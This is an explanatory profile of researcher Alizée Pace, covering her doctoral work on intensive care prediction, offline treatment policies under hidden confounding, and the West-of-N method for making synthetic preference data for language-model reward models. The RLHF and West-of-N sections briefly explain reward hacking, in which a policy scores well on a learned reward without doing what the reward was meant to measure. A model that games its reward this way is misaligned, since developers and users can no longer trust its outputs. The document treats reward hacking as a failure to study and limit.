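# Alizée Pace: research on clinical decisions and learning from human preferences

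## Education, doctorate and internships at Google

Alizée Pace is a machine learning researcher who studies how computers can learn from records of human decisions and from people's judgements about which of two outcomes is better. Pace received a doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2025 under Gunnar Rätsch and Bernhard Schölkopf, and interned at Google Research while studying for it. Most of Pace's papers concern intensive care, where hospital records show what doctors did and what happened next, but researchers cannot try out a new treatment rule on patients just to see how it performs. A smaller number concern the language models behind chatbots, which companies train partly on people's opinions of the models' answers.

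### The documented career

Pace's earlier degrees are hard to trace. In the doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), Pace thanks several mentors for help with study and career choices before the doctorate but names no earlier university. The first research on record is *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), a paper on turning data about doctors' choices into readable decision trees. Pace did part of that work before the doctorate began, then added experiments, code and writing during it. Both co-authors were at the University of Cambridge, where Mihaela van der Schaar runs a group on machine learning for medicine. Alex Chan was a doctoral student there and, according to the van der Schaar Lab, also worked mainly on how people, especially clinicians, make decisions. The paper lists Pace only at institutions in Zurich and Tübingen, and the collaboration alone does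 not show that Pace studied at Cambridge.

The doctorate is better documented. ELLIS is a European network for AI research with its own doctoral programme, and its profile *Alizée Pace* dates her academic track from 9 November 2021 to 9 November 2024, at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The profile also gives a second pair of dates, 1 September 2023 to 29 February 2024, without a label. Her project is listed as "Policy learning for clinical decision support", and its stated goal is a set of decision support tools for intensive care. The description does not mention language models or human preferences, which fill the last third of the finished thesis.

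The ETH AI Center, which brings together AI researchers from across the university, funded the doctorate jointly with ETH's computer science department. Pace joined the center's 2021 cohort, served as one of its fellows' representatives, and also belonged to ETH's Biomedical Informatics group. Some doctoral students who split their time between Zurich and Tübingen do so through the joint Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems. Pace's membership of it is unconfirmed, because the Max Planck Institute's entry for the thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards*, mentions only the ETH AI Center's fellowship programme. The entry dates the thesis to February 2025. Rätsch, Schölkopf, Giorgia Ramponi and Georg Martius examined it.

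Pace mentions more than one internship at Google Research but gives no dates. In the acknowledgments, Pace thanks Aliaksei Severyn and Sebastian Krause, both at Google, for supervision and guidance. One internship led to *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a way to make extra training data for language models without asking people for more opinions. Pace's four co-authors on the paper all worked at Google.

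In July 2024 Pace and eight others, including Ramponi, also organised a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings. The title, "Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists", refers to two groups of researchers, not to aligning AI systems with human values. The groups' goals and methods "sometimes diverge significantly", according to the workshop's abstract by Moulin, Ramponi and colleagues. Moulin's call for papers (2024) listed a session on open problems, as well as talks and posters, for 26 July in Vienna.

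The latest papers on CSAuthors's publication list for Alizée Pace are two from 2025: one on learning from preferences, and one in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* on monitoring the breathing of intensive care patients. Pace's role since the doctorate remains unconfirmed.

### Prediction, policy and reward

The thesis takes its simple plan from reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. The system, or agent, starts in some state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the cycle repeats. In intensive care, the state might be a patient's latest measurements and the action a dose of a drug. The reward might be a single point at the end if the patient survives. The problem is hard because an action that looks harmless now may cause trouble six hours later, so the agent has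 to evaluate each action by everything that follows from it.

Reinforcement learning has done well at complex games and at controlling the plasma in a fusion experiment. In a game, the rules define winning and the agent can play any number of times. Pace argues that important human decisions have neither advantage. Each part of the thesis addresses one element of the reinforcement learning cycle: the environment, the agent's behaviour, or the reward.

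Part I is about the environment, which here means predicting how a patient will develop. At each time step *t*, a prediction model receives the measurements taken so far, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ, and estimates a label *y*ₜ, for example whether the patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. Pace points out that a warning of cardiac arrest is more useful to a doctor than a forecast of the measurements themselves, such as an exact future heart rate. In hospital data, some variables arrive every couple of minutes and others once a day, and many values are missing. This is one reason older methods based on decision trees have often outperformed neural networks on such data.

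Part II covers policies, which, unlike warnings, specify which action to take in each situation. Formally, a policy π(*a* | *s*) gives the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent improves its policy by trying out actions, which would be indefensible with critically ill patients. Pace therefore works offline, using only recorded data.

There are two ways to do that. Imitation learning copies what the doctors in the records did and needs no reward. It is useful for describing current practice, and *POETREE* takes this approach. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a policy better than the recorded one, so it needs a reward and a way to estimate how well an action would have worked in cases where the doctors chose another.

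Such estimates can easily be wrong. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients survived on drug A, and four of five survived on drug B. A naive learner would choose B, because its survival rate is 80% rather than 70%. The standard remedy, called pessimism, is to lower each option's estimated value in proportion to the estimate's uncertainty. The standard error, a usual measure of sampling uncertainty, is about 1.4 percentage points for A and about 18 for B. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate gives about 69% for A and 62% for B, so the learner now chooses A.

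Pessimism about small samples does not help with hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and its outcome. For example, doctors may give a strong drug mostly to patients who look grey and clammy, but not record their appearance. Those patients die more often, with or without the drug, so the drug looks deadly in the data. More records of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in this mistake. One of Pace's papers in Part II addresses this problem.

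Part III is about the reward, a number that the cycle above took as given. In medicine, it is not obvious what this number should be. Pace lists survival, quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are) and the prevention of particular complications, which can favour different treatments. Pace prefers to learn the trade-offs from people's judgements rather than have a designer set them by hand. Developers commonly train language models from people's judgements too.

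The policy, the prediction model and the reward model depend on one another. A learner that cannot experiment can use the prediction model to simulate an untried policy, but it needs the reward model to judge the simulated result. A changed policy then leads to situations that the old data hardly cover, where the prediction and reward models become less reliable.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

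People find it easier to compare two treatments or two paragraphs than to score each out of a hundred, and two people may mean different things by a 70. The basic unit of data in learning from human preferences is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two options and a label marking the better one. For a language model, the options are two answers to the same question. In the clinical setting, they can be two ways a patient's stay might unfold.

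A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to score how good an output is. Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Pace and colleagues, *x* is the question, *y*₊ and *y*₋ are two answers, and *r* is the score. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is

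$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)} + e^{r(x,y_-)}}$$

If one answer has a score of 2 and another has a score of 1, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or roughly 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. A reward model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

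The scores are unknown at first, so training estimates them from the choices people made. It adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average logarithm of the probability above. If the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, that logarithm is about −0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point lower, the probability drops to 0.27 and the logarithm to −1.31, a penalty about four times as large. Training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

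The formula also gives every answer to a question a single score, so preferences must follow one ranking. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the scores are one point apart at each step, and the model must predict that people choose A over C about 88% of the time. It cannot represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also cannot distinguish a pair that everyone finds close from one that splits people into two camps with firm opposite views, because both come out near 50%. This simplification is tolerable for many tasks, but it is a real drawback for medical decisions, where experts may disagree for good reasons.

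With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model itself. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a language model against a reward model learned from people's preferences. The language model is now the policy. Its state is the question, its action is the whole answer, and the reward model supplies the reward. As Pace and colleagues set it out, training maximises

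$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second measures how far the policy π has drifted from a reference policy π₀, usually the same language model before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalised. With β at 0.1, a policy that averages 2.0 points at a distance of 5 comes to 1.5 overall, while one that averages 2.3 points at a distance of 10 comes to 1.3, so training favours the first.

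The brake is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, learned from a limited set of answers. A policy trained to score well may produce answers unlike any of those, where the scores mean little. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy scores well on a learned reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Offline treatment policies face much the same danger when they favour a drug that hardly any recorded patient received. The brake limits the damage but does not improve the reward model. The model's quality depends on the preference data, and good data are slow and expensive to collect from either doctors or paid raters.

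### Authorship of the papers

The thesis consists of six papers, two for each part, and includes a statement of who did what. Pace's share of the work varies between papers. Both papers in Part I are about prediction and have shared first authorship. Pace and Hugo Yèche contributed equally to the first, which changes how a model learns from the time before an emergency. Pace, Rita Kuznetsova and Manuel Burger contributed equally to the second, which is about how a neural network should take in each set of measurements.

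Pace was the main contributor to the other four papers: *POETREE* and the hidden confounding paper in Part II, and the two reward papers in Part III, *West-of-N* and one on asking experts for preferences when experimenting is impossible. Pace designed the methods, developed the theory, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. The co-authors contributed to everything except the code and experiments. The statement is Pace's own account, though three of the four examiners co-wrote papers it covers. The thesis dates the paper on asking experts to 2024, but the dblp bibliography's entry for *Alizée Pace* lists it at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

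Four other papers from the same years are not part of the thesis. Pace shares first authorship equally with three others on the study of respiratory monitoring that later appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Haobo Li is first author on the paper about grouping similar patients, Cristian Drudi on the one about treating heart failure, and Sam Houliston on the one about making a language model's preference training more cautious where the preferences are uncertain.

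## Predicting and explaining decisions in intensive care

### Imitating doctors with a readable tree

In *POETREE*, the earliest of the thesis papers, Pace and colleagues try to describe how doctors make decisions. Medical practice varies widely between hospitals and regions, and a readable account of what doctors do would make those differences easier to discuss. A neural network can imitate doctors, but people can't tell from its weights why it chooses a treatment. Decision trees are more familiar because many clinical guidelines already take that form: if the temperature is above 38 °C, check the white blood cell count, and so on until you reach a treatment.

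An ordinary tree sends each patient firmly left or right at every split. This makes it hard to train by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, which improves a model through many small adjustments. Moving a threshold from 38.0 to 38.1 °C changes nothing for most patients and flips the answer for a few, so there is no smooth slope to follow. POETREE uses soft splits instead. Each one computes a probability of going right,

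$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where *x* is the list of measurements, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a split uses only temperature, with a weight of 2 per degree and a midpoint of 38 °C. A patient at 38.5 °C goes right with probability 0.73, and one at 39.5 °C with probability 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching the leaf at its end, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible actions. After training, the method keeps only the largest weight at each split, which turns it back into a threshold on a single measurement.

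The tree starts with one split and two leaves. The algorithm then takes each leaf in turn, replaces it with a new split, and trains only the new part. It keeps the split if predictions on held-out patients improve; otherwise, the leaf is final. Once every leaf is final, the algorithm retrains the whole tree and cuts off branches that patients rarely reach. On the dementia data described below, trees grown this way were a little over three levels deep on average.

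Doctors also remember what happened earlier, so each leaf produces a short summary of the patient's history, in numbers, as well as an action and a forecast of the next measurements. At the next visit, the same tree receives that summary and the new measurements, so its thresholds can shift. In the antibiotics example, the temperature that triggers treatment changes if the patient already seems to have an infection.

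Pace and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first covers 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and the task is to predict whether the doctor ordered a brain scan at each visit. The second covers antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive care patients. The third is a simulation in which the known rule is to treat anyone who tested positive at any of the last three time steps. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random case in which the doctor acted above a random case in which the doctor did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. INTERPOLE is an earlier readable method that draws the doctor's beliefs about a disease as a point inside a triangle. The last column is the average clarity score from five practising UK doctors.

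| Method | Brain scans | Antibiotics | Simulation | Clarity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 8.3 |
| Neural network with history | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| INTERPOLE | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 7.3 |
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 | – | 9.3 |

In simulation, POETREE finds a simple rule where one exists, which is a strong result. On real records it does about as well as the neural network. That is respectable for a model a doctor can read, but 0.62 is not far above chance. Simplifying the tree also lowers its score. In a separate test in the thesis, Pace reports 0.62 for the brain scan tree with all its weights and 0.59 after it is reduced to single thresholds, so the version people can read ties with the neural network.

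The brain scan tree does make medical sense. It calls for scans while a diagnosis is in doubt and stops once dementia is clear, much as a published guideline advises. At 8.4% of visits, the tree gave a scan a probability of at least 90%, but the doctor did not order one. Pace suggests that these could be mistakes, but they could equally be cases where the doctor knew something that wasn't in the record.

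In a small survey, five doctors said the flow chart resembled their own way of ruling things out, but they found the history summary hard to interpret. They rated how well they understood the model, but nobody tested whether reading it changed their decisions.

### Softer labels for early warnings

Researchers usually train warning systems for intensive care on old patient records, labeling each time point 1 if, say, circulatory failure began within the next 12 hours, and 0 if it did not. Two patients who look the same on the monitors can therefore get different labels, because one is 11 hours and 55 minutes from failure and the other is ten minutes further away. Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, found that models trained on such labels do worst near the 12-hour boundary. The share of positive time points they detect is roughly five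 times higher just before the event than at the boundary. Misses near the boundary also matter least, because there is still time for a later alarm.

Their remedy is to let the label fall gradually as the event lies further ahead. The simplest version is a staircase. With *H* horizons, the label is

$$q = 1 - \frac{k}{H}$$

where *k* is the number of horizons shorter than the time left before the event. Take horizons of 8, 16 and 24 hours. A time point five hours before failure gets a label of 1, because no horizon is shorter than five hours. At ten hours the label is 2/3, at 20 hours it is 1/3, and beyond 24 hours it is 0.

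This staircase has a close relative in earlier work. In multi-horizon prediction, a model answers a separate yes-or-no question for each horizon. Ten hours before failure, the correct answers to "within 8, 16 or 24 hours?" are no, yes and yes. If the model must give one probability *p* for all three, its total training penalty is

$$-\log(1-p) - 2\log p$$

which is smallest at *p* = 2/3, exactly the staircase label. The earlier method is thus a special case of label smoothing, as long as its separate outputs add little. On most measures they did not.

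The version that worked best falls along an exponential curve. Over a 24-hour range, with *u* the hours left before the event and γ the rate of decay, it comes to

$$q(u) = \frac{e^{-\gamma u} - e^{-24\gamma}}{1 - e^{-24\gamma}}$$

When γ is 0.2, the label is 0.82 one hour before the event, 0.30 at six hours and 0.08 at twelve. The researchers choose the alarm threshold afterwards, so low labels do not prevent an alarm.

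They tested the method on two public benchmarks. The task was to predict circulatory failure within 12 hours in HiRID, which holds about 33,000 intensive care stays in Bern, and death within 24 hours in MIMIC-III, which holds about 40,000 stays in Boston. Both events are rare, with 4.3% of time points positive in HiRID and 2.1% in MIMIC-III, so false alarms are the main practical problem. They therefore set each threshold so that half of the flagged time points were correct. They counted an event as caught if the model flagged at least one time point in the window before it.

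| Training method | Circulatory failures caught | Deaths caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 0/1 labels | 82.8% | 69.7% |
| Staircase labels | 83.4% | 70.4% |
| Multi-horizon prediction | 85.2% | 70.3% |
| Landmarking | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Exponential labels | 92.5% | 71.8% |

Yèche and colleagues emphasise that the exponential labels cut missed circulatory failures from 303 to 152 out of 2,045, compared with multi-horizon prediction. The model detected the additional events 104 minutes ahead on average. But landmarking, a technique borrowed from survival analysis, does better than multi-horizon prediction on this task. It misses about 223 events, so the exponential labels reduce missed events by about a third compared with landmarking. For deaths, the gain is small compared with every other method.

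The staircase barely helps. A simpler change, keeping the hard 0/1 label but moving its boundary closer to the event, worked almost as well as the exponential curve for circulatory failure but did not improve predictions of death. Much of the benefit for circulatory failure therefore seems to come from training the model less strictly to predict it many hours ahead. Pace notes that the method assumes signals are weaker further from the event, which is true in these records but may not be elsewhere.

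### Respiratory failure, and the question of a trial

Yèche and colleagues also tried to predict respiratory failure, and every method they tested did little better than chance. They attributed the poor results to ambiguous labels. Respiratory failure depends on the oxygen in arterial blood, which staff can measure only when they draw a sample.

In *RMS*, a larger team that included Pace (Hüser, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) later built a full monitoring system for this problem. They trained one model to estimate blood oxygen between samples, and another to estimate every five minutes the risk of moderate or severe failure in the next 24 hours. They used boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, instead of a neural network. The system predicted 80% of failures, and 45% of its alarms were correct. At that setting, it caught 65% of failures more than ten hours ahead. On days without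 a failure, it raised two-thirds fewer false alarms than a simple threshold based on oxygen saturation and oxygen supply.

Results were weaker for neurological and trauma patients. In records from Amsterdam, precision fell to 38% at the same 80% recall. Retraining on the Amsterdam records did not help, so the drop is probably due more to those patients and their data than to moving the model. Adding drug data helped slightly in Bern but made the model transfer poorly to Amsterdam, because the two hospitals use drugs such as heparin and propofol differently and the model had partly learned how doctors in Bern prescribe.

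All of this is prediction on past records. Burger, Pasquier and colleagues have since compared published models from this line of work with intensive care clinicians in *A study on intensive care early event prediction*. In their early results, the models were better at predicting circulatory and respiratory failure. This is useful because a warning adds little if the doctor already expects the event. Only a clinical trial can show whether patients do better when doctors receive the warnings, and as of December 2026, no results are known from a trial of the Zurich group's early warnings.

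### Hidden confounding and compatible worlds

Recommending a treatment is harder than predicting an event because the records contain only the treatments doctors chose, and doctors had reasons for choosing them. Suppose 300 of 500 patients who received a drug survived, compared with 400 of 500 who went without it. The drug would look harmful.

Now suppose half of the 1,000 patients were severely ill in a way that doctors could see but did not record. Doctors gave the drug to 400 of the 500 severe cases and to 100 of the 500 mild ones. Among severe patients, 210 of 400 survived with the drug (52.5%) and 40 of 100 without it (40%). Among mild patients, 90% survived either way. The totals are still 300 survivors with the drug and 400 without, so the records are exactly the same. But in this version the drug helps, because about 71% of patients would survive if everyone received it, compared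 with 65% if no one did.

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) calls each such story a compatible world. It consists of a hidden factor, an account of how doctors respond to that factor, and an account of how patients fare, which together reproduce the recorded data. "Nonidentifiable" means that the true world cannot be determined from the records alone, however many there are.

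Earlier methods mostly escaped this by assuming more, for example that the records contain a good stand-in for the hidden factor. Pace and colleagues instead try to measure how much the worlds disagree. Let *Q* be the estimated value of an action in a given state, meaning the total reward expected to follow from it. Let *w* be a compatible world and θ the parameters of a model fitted within that world. The total variance of *Q* then splits into three parts:

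$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid \theta, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w])]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}_\theta\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w])}_{\text{delphic}}$$

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is due to chance, because two identical patients can have different outcomes. The epistemic part comes from limited data and shrinks as records accumulate. The delphic part, named for its ambiguity, is how much the value of a decision varies between worlds. In the example, it is the gap between the value of giving the drug in one world, 0.60, and in the other, about 0.71.

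The method trains a small collection of world models. Each one infers a hidden factor for every patient from the whole recorded stay, then uses it to predict the doctor's decisions and the patient's outcome. The models differ in their design and in how many hidden factors they allow, so that they explain the data in different ways. The method then uses each model to estimate the value of a new policy by reweighting the records. If, under one model, doctors gave a drug to similar patients 80% of the time and the new policy would give it 40% of the time, the cases where doctors gave the drug count half as much.

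The spread of the answers becomes a penalty during training:

$$Q' = Q - \lambda u$$

Here *u* is the variance of the estimated value across worlds, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is again a form of pessimism, but it responds to disagreement between worlds instead of small samples. Pace and colleagues add it to Conservative Q-Learning, a standard offline method that already lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the records.

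The method's weak point is that a handful of models cannot cover every possible world that fits the data. If all of them miss the true world in the same way, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be too small. In the simulation below, the measured uncertainty levelled off after a few models, which is encouraging but proves nothing about the worlds left out. Pace treats the best way to approximate the full set of worlds as an open question.

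### Testing the delphic method

The cleanest test is a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the truth is known in a simulation. The simulated doctors know whether a patient has diabetes, but the learner does not. Both can choose any combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Pace and colleagues measure confounding by Γ, the largest ratio between the doctors' probabilities of choosing the same action under two values of the hidden factor. In the drug example above, Γ is 80% divided by 20%, or 4.

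With Γ at 46, the delphic method scored 54.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. Plain imitation of the doctors scored 38.5. Conservative Q-Learning without the new penalty, a method that tries to improve on the doctors but ignores the hidden factor, did worse, at 31.1. Planning for the worst of the compatible worlds scored 18.1, and a learner free to experiment in the simulator reached 67.8. Delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, as it should be, because they are the only treatment whose effect depends on diabetes in this simulation.

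To test the method on real records, the team returned to HiRID and the choice of fluids and vasopressors. They hid up to 14 recorded variables from the learner, including age, weight and diagnoses, but included them when scoring the resulting policies. With all 14 hidden, the delphic method scored 62.2, against 59.6 for imitation and 59.3 for Conservative Q-Learning. With nothing deliberately hidden, Conservative Q-Learning scored slightly higher than the delphic method, at 68.2 against 67.6, a difference within the margin of error. As one would hope, the penalty helped most when confounding was strong and did little harm when it was weak.

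These scores are estimates of how patients would have fared, because nobody received the recommended treatments. The scoring can correct only for the variables that the team deliberately hid. Anything the Bern doctors saw but did not record distorts both the policy and its score, although the method was designed to address this problem.

Six clinicians from Switzerland and the UK gave a second opinion on 45 simulated patients, without knowing which method had produced each action. When all 14 variables were hidden, they preferred the delphic policy to plain imitation about 58% of the time, and Conservative Q-Learning to imitation about 41% of the time. When nothing was hidden, they preferred imitation to both. The clinicians agreed with one another only about 66% of the time, so a 58% preference is weak evidence.

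The delphic policy differed most from real practice in the sickest patients, to whom it gave less fluid and fewer vasopressors. Pace considers this reasonable under uncertainty, and one clinician said they too would be more conservative when information is missing. But this is not obviously the safe choice, because the value of withholding a drug is also uncertain. In the worked example, survival differs more between the two worlds when the drug is withheld (80% against 65%) than when it is given.

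*Reinforcement Learning for Heart Failure Treatment Optimization in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024), led by Cristian Drudi, used American hospital records to learn a policy for when to give vasopressors and diuretics, which help the body shed fluid. Its abstract reports a mortality reduction of about 20% compared with what clinicians did. The same caution applies here, because this is an estimate from past records and no patient was treated according to the policy. The abstract acknowledges the lack of external validation and the limits of the evaluation. If doctors gave more vasopressors to patients who looked worse than their charts suggested, hidden confounding could account for part of the estimated reduction.

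## West-of-N: making preference data for reward models

Reward models depend on costly human comparisons because summaries and chatbot answers have no outcome data comparable to hospital records of what happened to a patient. At Google, Pace worked on a way to make more preference pairs automatically.

Pace and colleagues released *West-of-N* in January 2024 and presented it that year at an ICLR workshop on data problems. Their October 2024 revision changed the subtitle from "Synthetic Preference Generation for Improved Reward Modeling" to "Synthetic Preferences for Self-Improving Reward Models". The 2025 thesis still lists the paper as a preprint under review, and no later publication is known as of December 2026. The language models used in *West-of-N* are now old, but its basic step of pairing the best of many responses with the worst had become common practice by 2025.

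### How the method works

The method builds on Best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers already used Best-of-N to pick good answers for training language models. Pace and colleagues used it to train the reward model itself and kept the worst response as well as the best, hence "West".

Suppose the task is to summarise Reddit posts, and people have compared some pairs of summaries. The first step is to train a base preference model on those comparisons. Given two summaries, this model predicts which one people would prefer. It doesn't score each summary separately, so it avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption that all preferences follow one ranking.

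Next, the language model writes 64 summaries of a new post that nobody has rated. Comparing every possible pair would take 2,016 comparisons, so the method runs a knockout tournament, which takes 94. It splits the summaries into 32 random pairs, then compares the winners with each other to find the best summary and the losers with each other to find the worst. These two summaries become a new preference pair, and the method discards the other 62.

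An optional filter then removes pairs that the base model is less confident about, or whose responses the language model was unlikely to generate. Finally, a new reward model trains on an equal mix of human pairs and West-of-N pairs. This new model does score each response individually, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single answer.

This is a form of self-training, in which a first model labels data to train a second. The second model could learn the first one's mistakes, but West-of-N reduces this risk by choosing pairs that are easy to label. If response quality follows a bell curve, two random responses are about 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, while the best and worst of 64 are about 4.7 apart. A model that often misjudges close pairs may still label most of these best-and-worst pairs correctly.

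The pairs are also on-policy, meaning that both responses come from the language model being trained, whose responses the reward model will later score. Many of the summaries that people rated came from other systems, and the language model in the experiments was very unlikely to write them. Its own West-of-N summaries were orders of magnitude more likely, even though the best and worst of 64 are unusual by design.

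### AI labels and contrasting prompts

Two earlier methods also make preference pairs without asking people. In one of them, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large language model compares two responses and labels one as better. These labels are cheap but can be wrong, especially when the responses are close in quality.

Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD) creates preference pairs without a judge. A language model writes one response to a prompt that asks for, say, an accurate summary, and another to a prompt that asks for an inaccurate one. The first automatically counts as better. But the errors in a deliberately inaccurate summary may look nothing like those a language model makes when asked for an accurate one.

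In Pace and colleagues' experiments, West-of-N was the only one of the three methods that trained on the language model's own responses, so some of its lead may come from that rather than from how it chooses the pairs. They describe West-of-N as the only one that is both on-policy and low in noise. They also describe RLAIF as on-policy, but in their experiments the AI labelled pairs of responses that were already in the human datasets. For RLCD on the Reddit task, a different and larger language model, PaLM 2 Bison, wrote the responses.

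### What the theorem guarantees

The paper includes a short theorem on how often the labels are right. Let *P*\* be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and let *P*θ be the base model's estimate. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than ε, for any pair of responses. As N grows without limit, the probability that the best response really is better than the worst is then at least

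$$1 - 2\varepsilon$$

If ε = 0.1 and everyone agrees which response is better in some possible pair, that pair's true probability is 1, and the base model's estimate for it must be at least 0.9. West-of-N picks the pair with the highest estimate, so its chosen pair also has an estimate of at least 0.9. That estimate may be up to 0.1 too high, so the chosen pair's true probability is at least 0.8.

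The argument depends on that first pair, the one everyone agrees on. If the clearest available pair has a true probability of 0.9, the guarantee drops to 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no pair with finite scores reaches a probability of 1, although a very good and a very bad response can come close. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the base model gets worse, falling to 50%, the same as chance, at ε = 0.25.

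The error bound is the more doubtful assumption, because it must hold for every response. Suppose one of the 64 summaries is fluent and detailed but gets the story wrong. People might split evenly between it and a clumsy but correct one, while the base model gives a 95% probability that they prefer the fluent one, an error of 0.45. Such a pair could be rare and barely affect the model's average accuracy, but West-of-N searches for the pair with the highest confidence, so it is likely to select this one, which is a small case of reward hacking.

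Pace and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough N could lead the method to exploit the base model's mistakes. They compared the method's labels with GPT-4's judgments, and agreement rose as N increased from 2 to 8 to 64. At 64, agreement was higher than it was for pairs that human raters had labelled with confidence. This is better evidence for the method than the theorem is, though it depends on GPT-4's judgment and does not cover N above 64.

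### Results against human data

The experiments used three public datasets. Reddit TL;DR has 64,000 pairs of summaries that people compared, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data has 170,000 pairs of chatbot responses. For these two, the language model and the reward model were versions of T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. The third, UltraFeedback, has 64,000 prompts with responses rated by GPT-4, and the team used the much smaller Gemma 2B for it.

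To compare West-of-N with human labelling, Pace and colleagues trained the base model on half of the human pairs. They then added either synthetic pairs, made with prompts from the other half, or the remaining human pairs. Accuracy is the share of held-out human comparisons that the reward model gets right. The other columns show how often a judge preferred the resulting summary to one from the language model before this stage of training. "Best of 64" means the reward model picked one of 64 summaries, and "after RL" means the language model had been trained against the reward model. The trained judge is a small model fitted to held-out human comparisons. These are the Reddit results, as reported in Pace's thesis.

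| Training data | Accuracy | Best of 64, trained judge | Best of 64, GPT-4 | After RL, trained judge | After RL, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% | 72.8% | 82.2% | 69.2% |
| Half, plus RLAIF | 71.1% | 88.3% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 68.8% |
| Half, plus RLCD | 68.8% | 86.8% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Half, plus West-of-N | 72.5% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 85.1% | 70.9% |
| All the human pairs | 71.6% | 89.7% | 73.7% | 83.2% | 70.6% |

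West-of-N comes first in every column, but the margins are often small. The reported accuracy gain of up to about 2.3% is relative. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5%, or 1.6 percentage points. Adding the other half of the human data raised accuracy by 0.7 points, less than West-of-N did.

The last column matters most because it measures the language model itself, and there West-of-N leads full human data by only 0.3 points. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, so its standard error is about 1.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 2 points. The 0.3-point lead is well within sampling noise, and even the 1.7-point gain over half the human data could be chance. The clearest gain is in picking the best of 64 summaries, where the trained judge's win rate rises by 5.2 points. In a separate head-to-head test, GPT-4 also favoured the West-of-N language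 model over the one trained with all the human data.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, full human data did slightly better than West-of-N. West-of-N had higher accuracy (66.7% against 66.1%), but full human data scored higher on both best-of-64 measures, with 74.2% against 73.8% using the trained judge and 81.6% against 80.9% using GPT-4. On the harmlessness data, West-of-N raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 72.3% to 81.8%, and full human data raised it to 82.7%. The abstract fairly calls the effect "comparable" to adding a similar amount of human data, but the introduction's stronger claim, "comparable to or greater than", depends on the Reddit results.

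The judges are also a weak point, since no people rated the final outputs. On the helpfulness data, adding RLAIF pairs lowered the win rate from 73.4% to 68.7% according to the trained judge, but raised it from 77.5% to 80.5% according to GPT-4. Pace and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be biased towards models trained on AI labels. They did avoid judging responses with the reward model that had selected them, since that model would have favoured any responses that exploited its errors.

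### Where the gains come from

Self-training alone does not explain the improvement. When Pace and colleagues sampled only two responses per prompt and let the base model label them, accuracy on Reddit fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. Pairing the best of 64 responses with a random one lowered accuracy further, to 69.5%, although the reward model became somewhat better at picking summaries. Only pairing the best with the worst improved both accuracy and the choice of summaries. Filtering out pairs labeled with less confidence helped a little more.

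Part of the gain may come from the type of base model. The side-by-side model, trained on the same half of the human data, was already 72.5% accurate on Reddit, the same as the final reward model. West-of-N may therefore have mostly transferred that accuracy to a model that can score single responses, which would still be useful because reinforcement learning needs such scores. But this can't explain all of the gain, because the method also helped, though by less, when the base model was an ordinary reward model.

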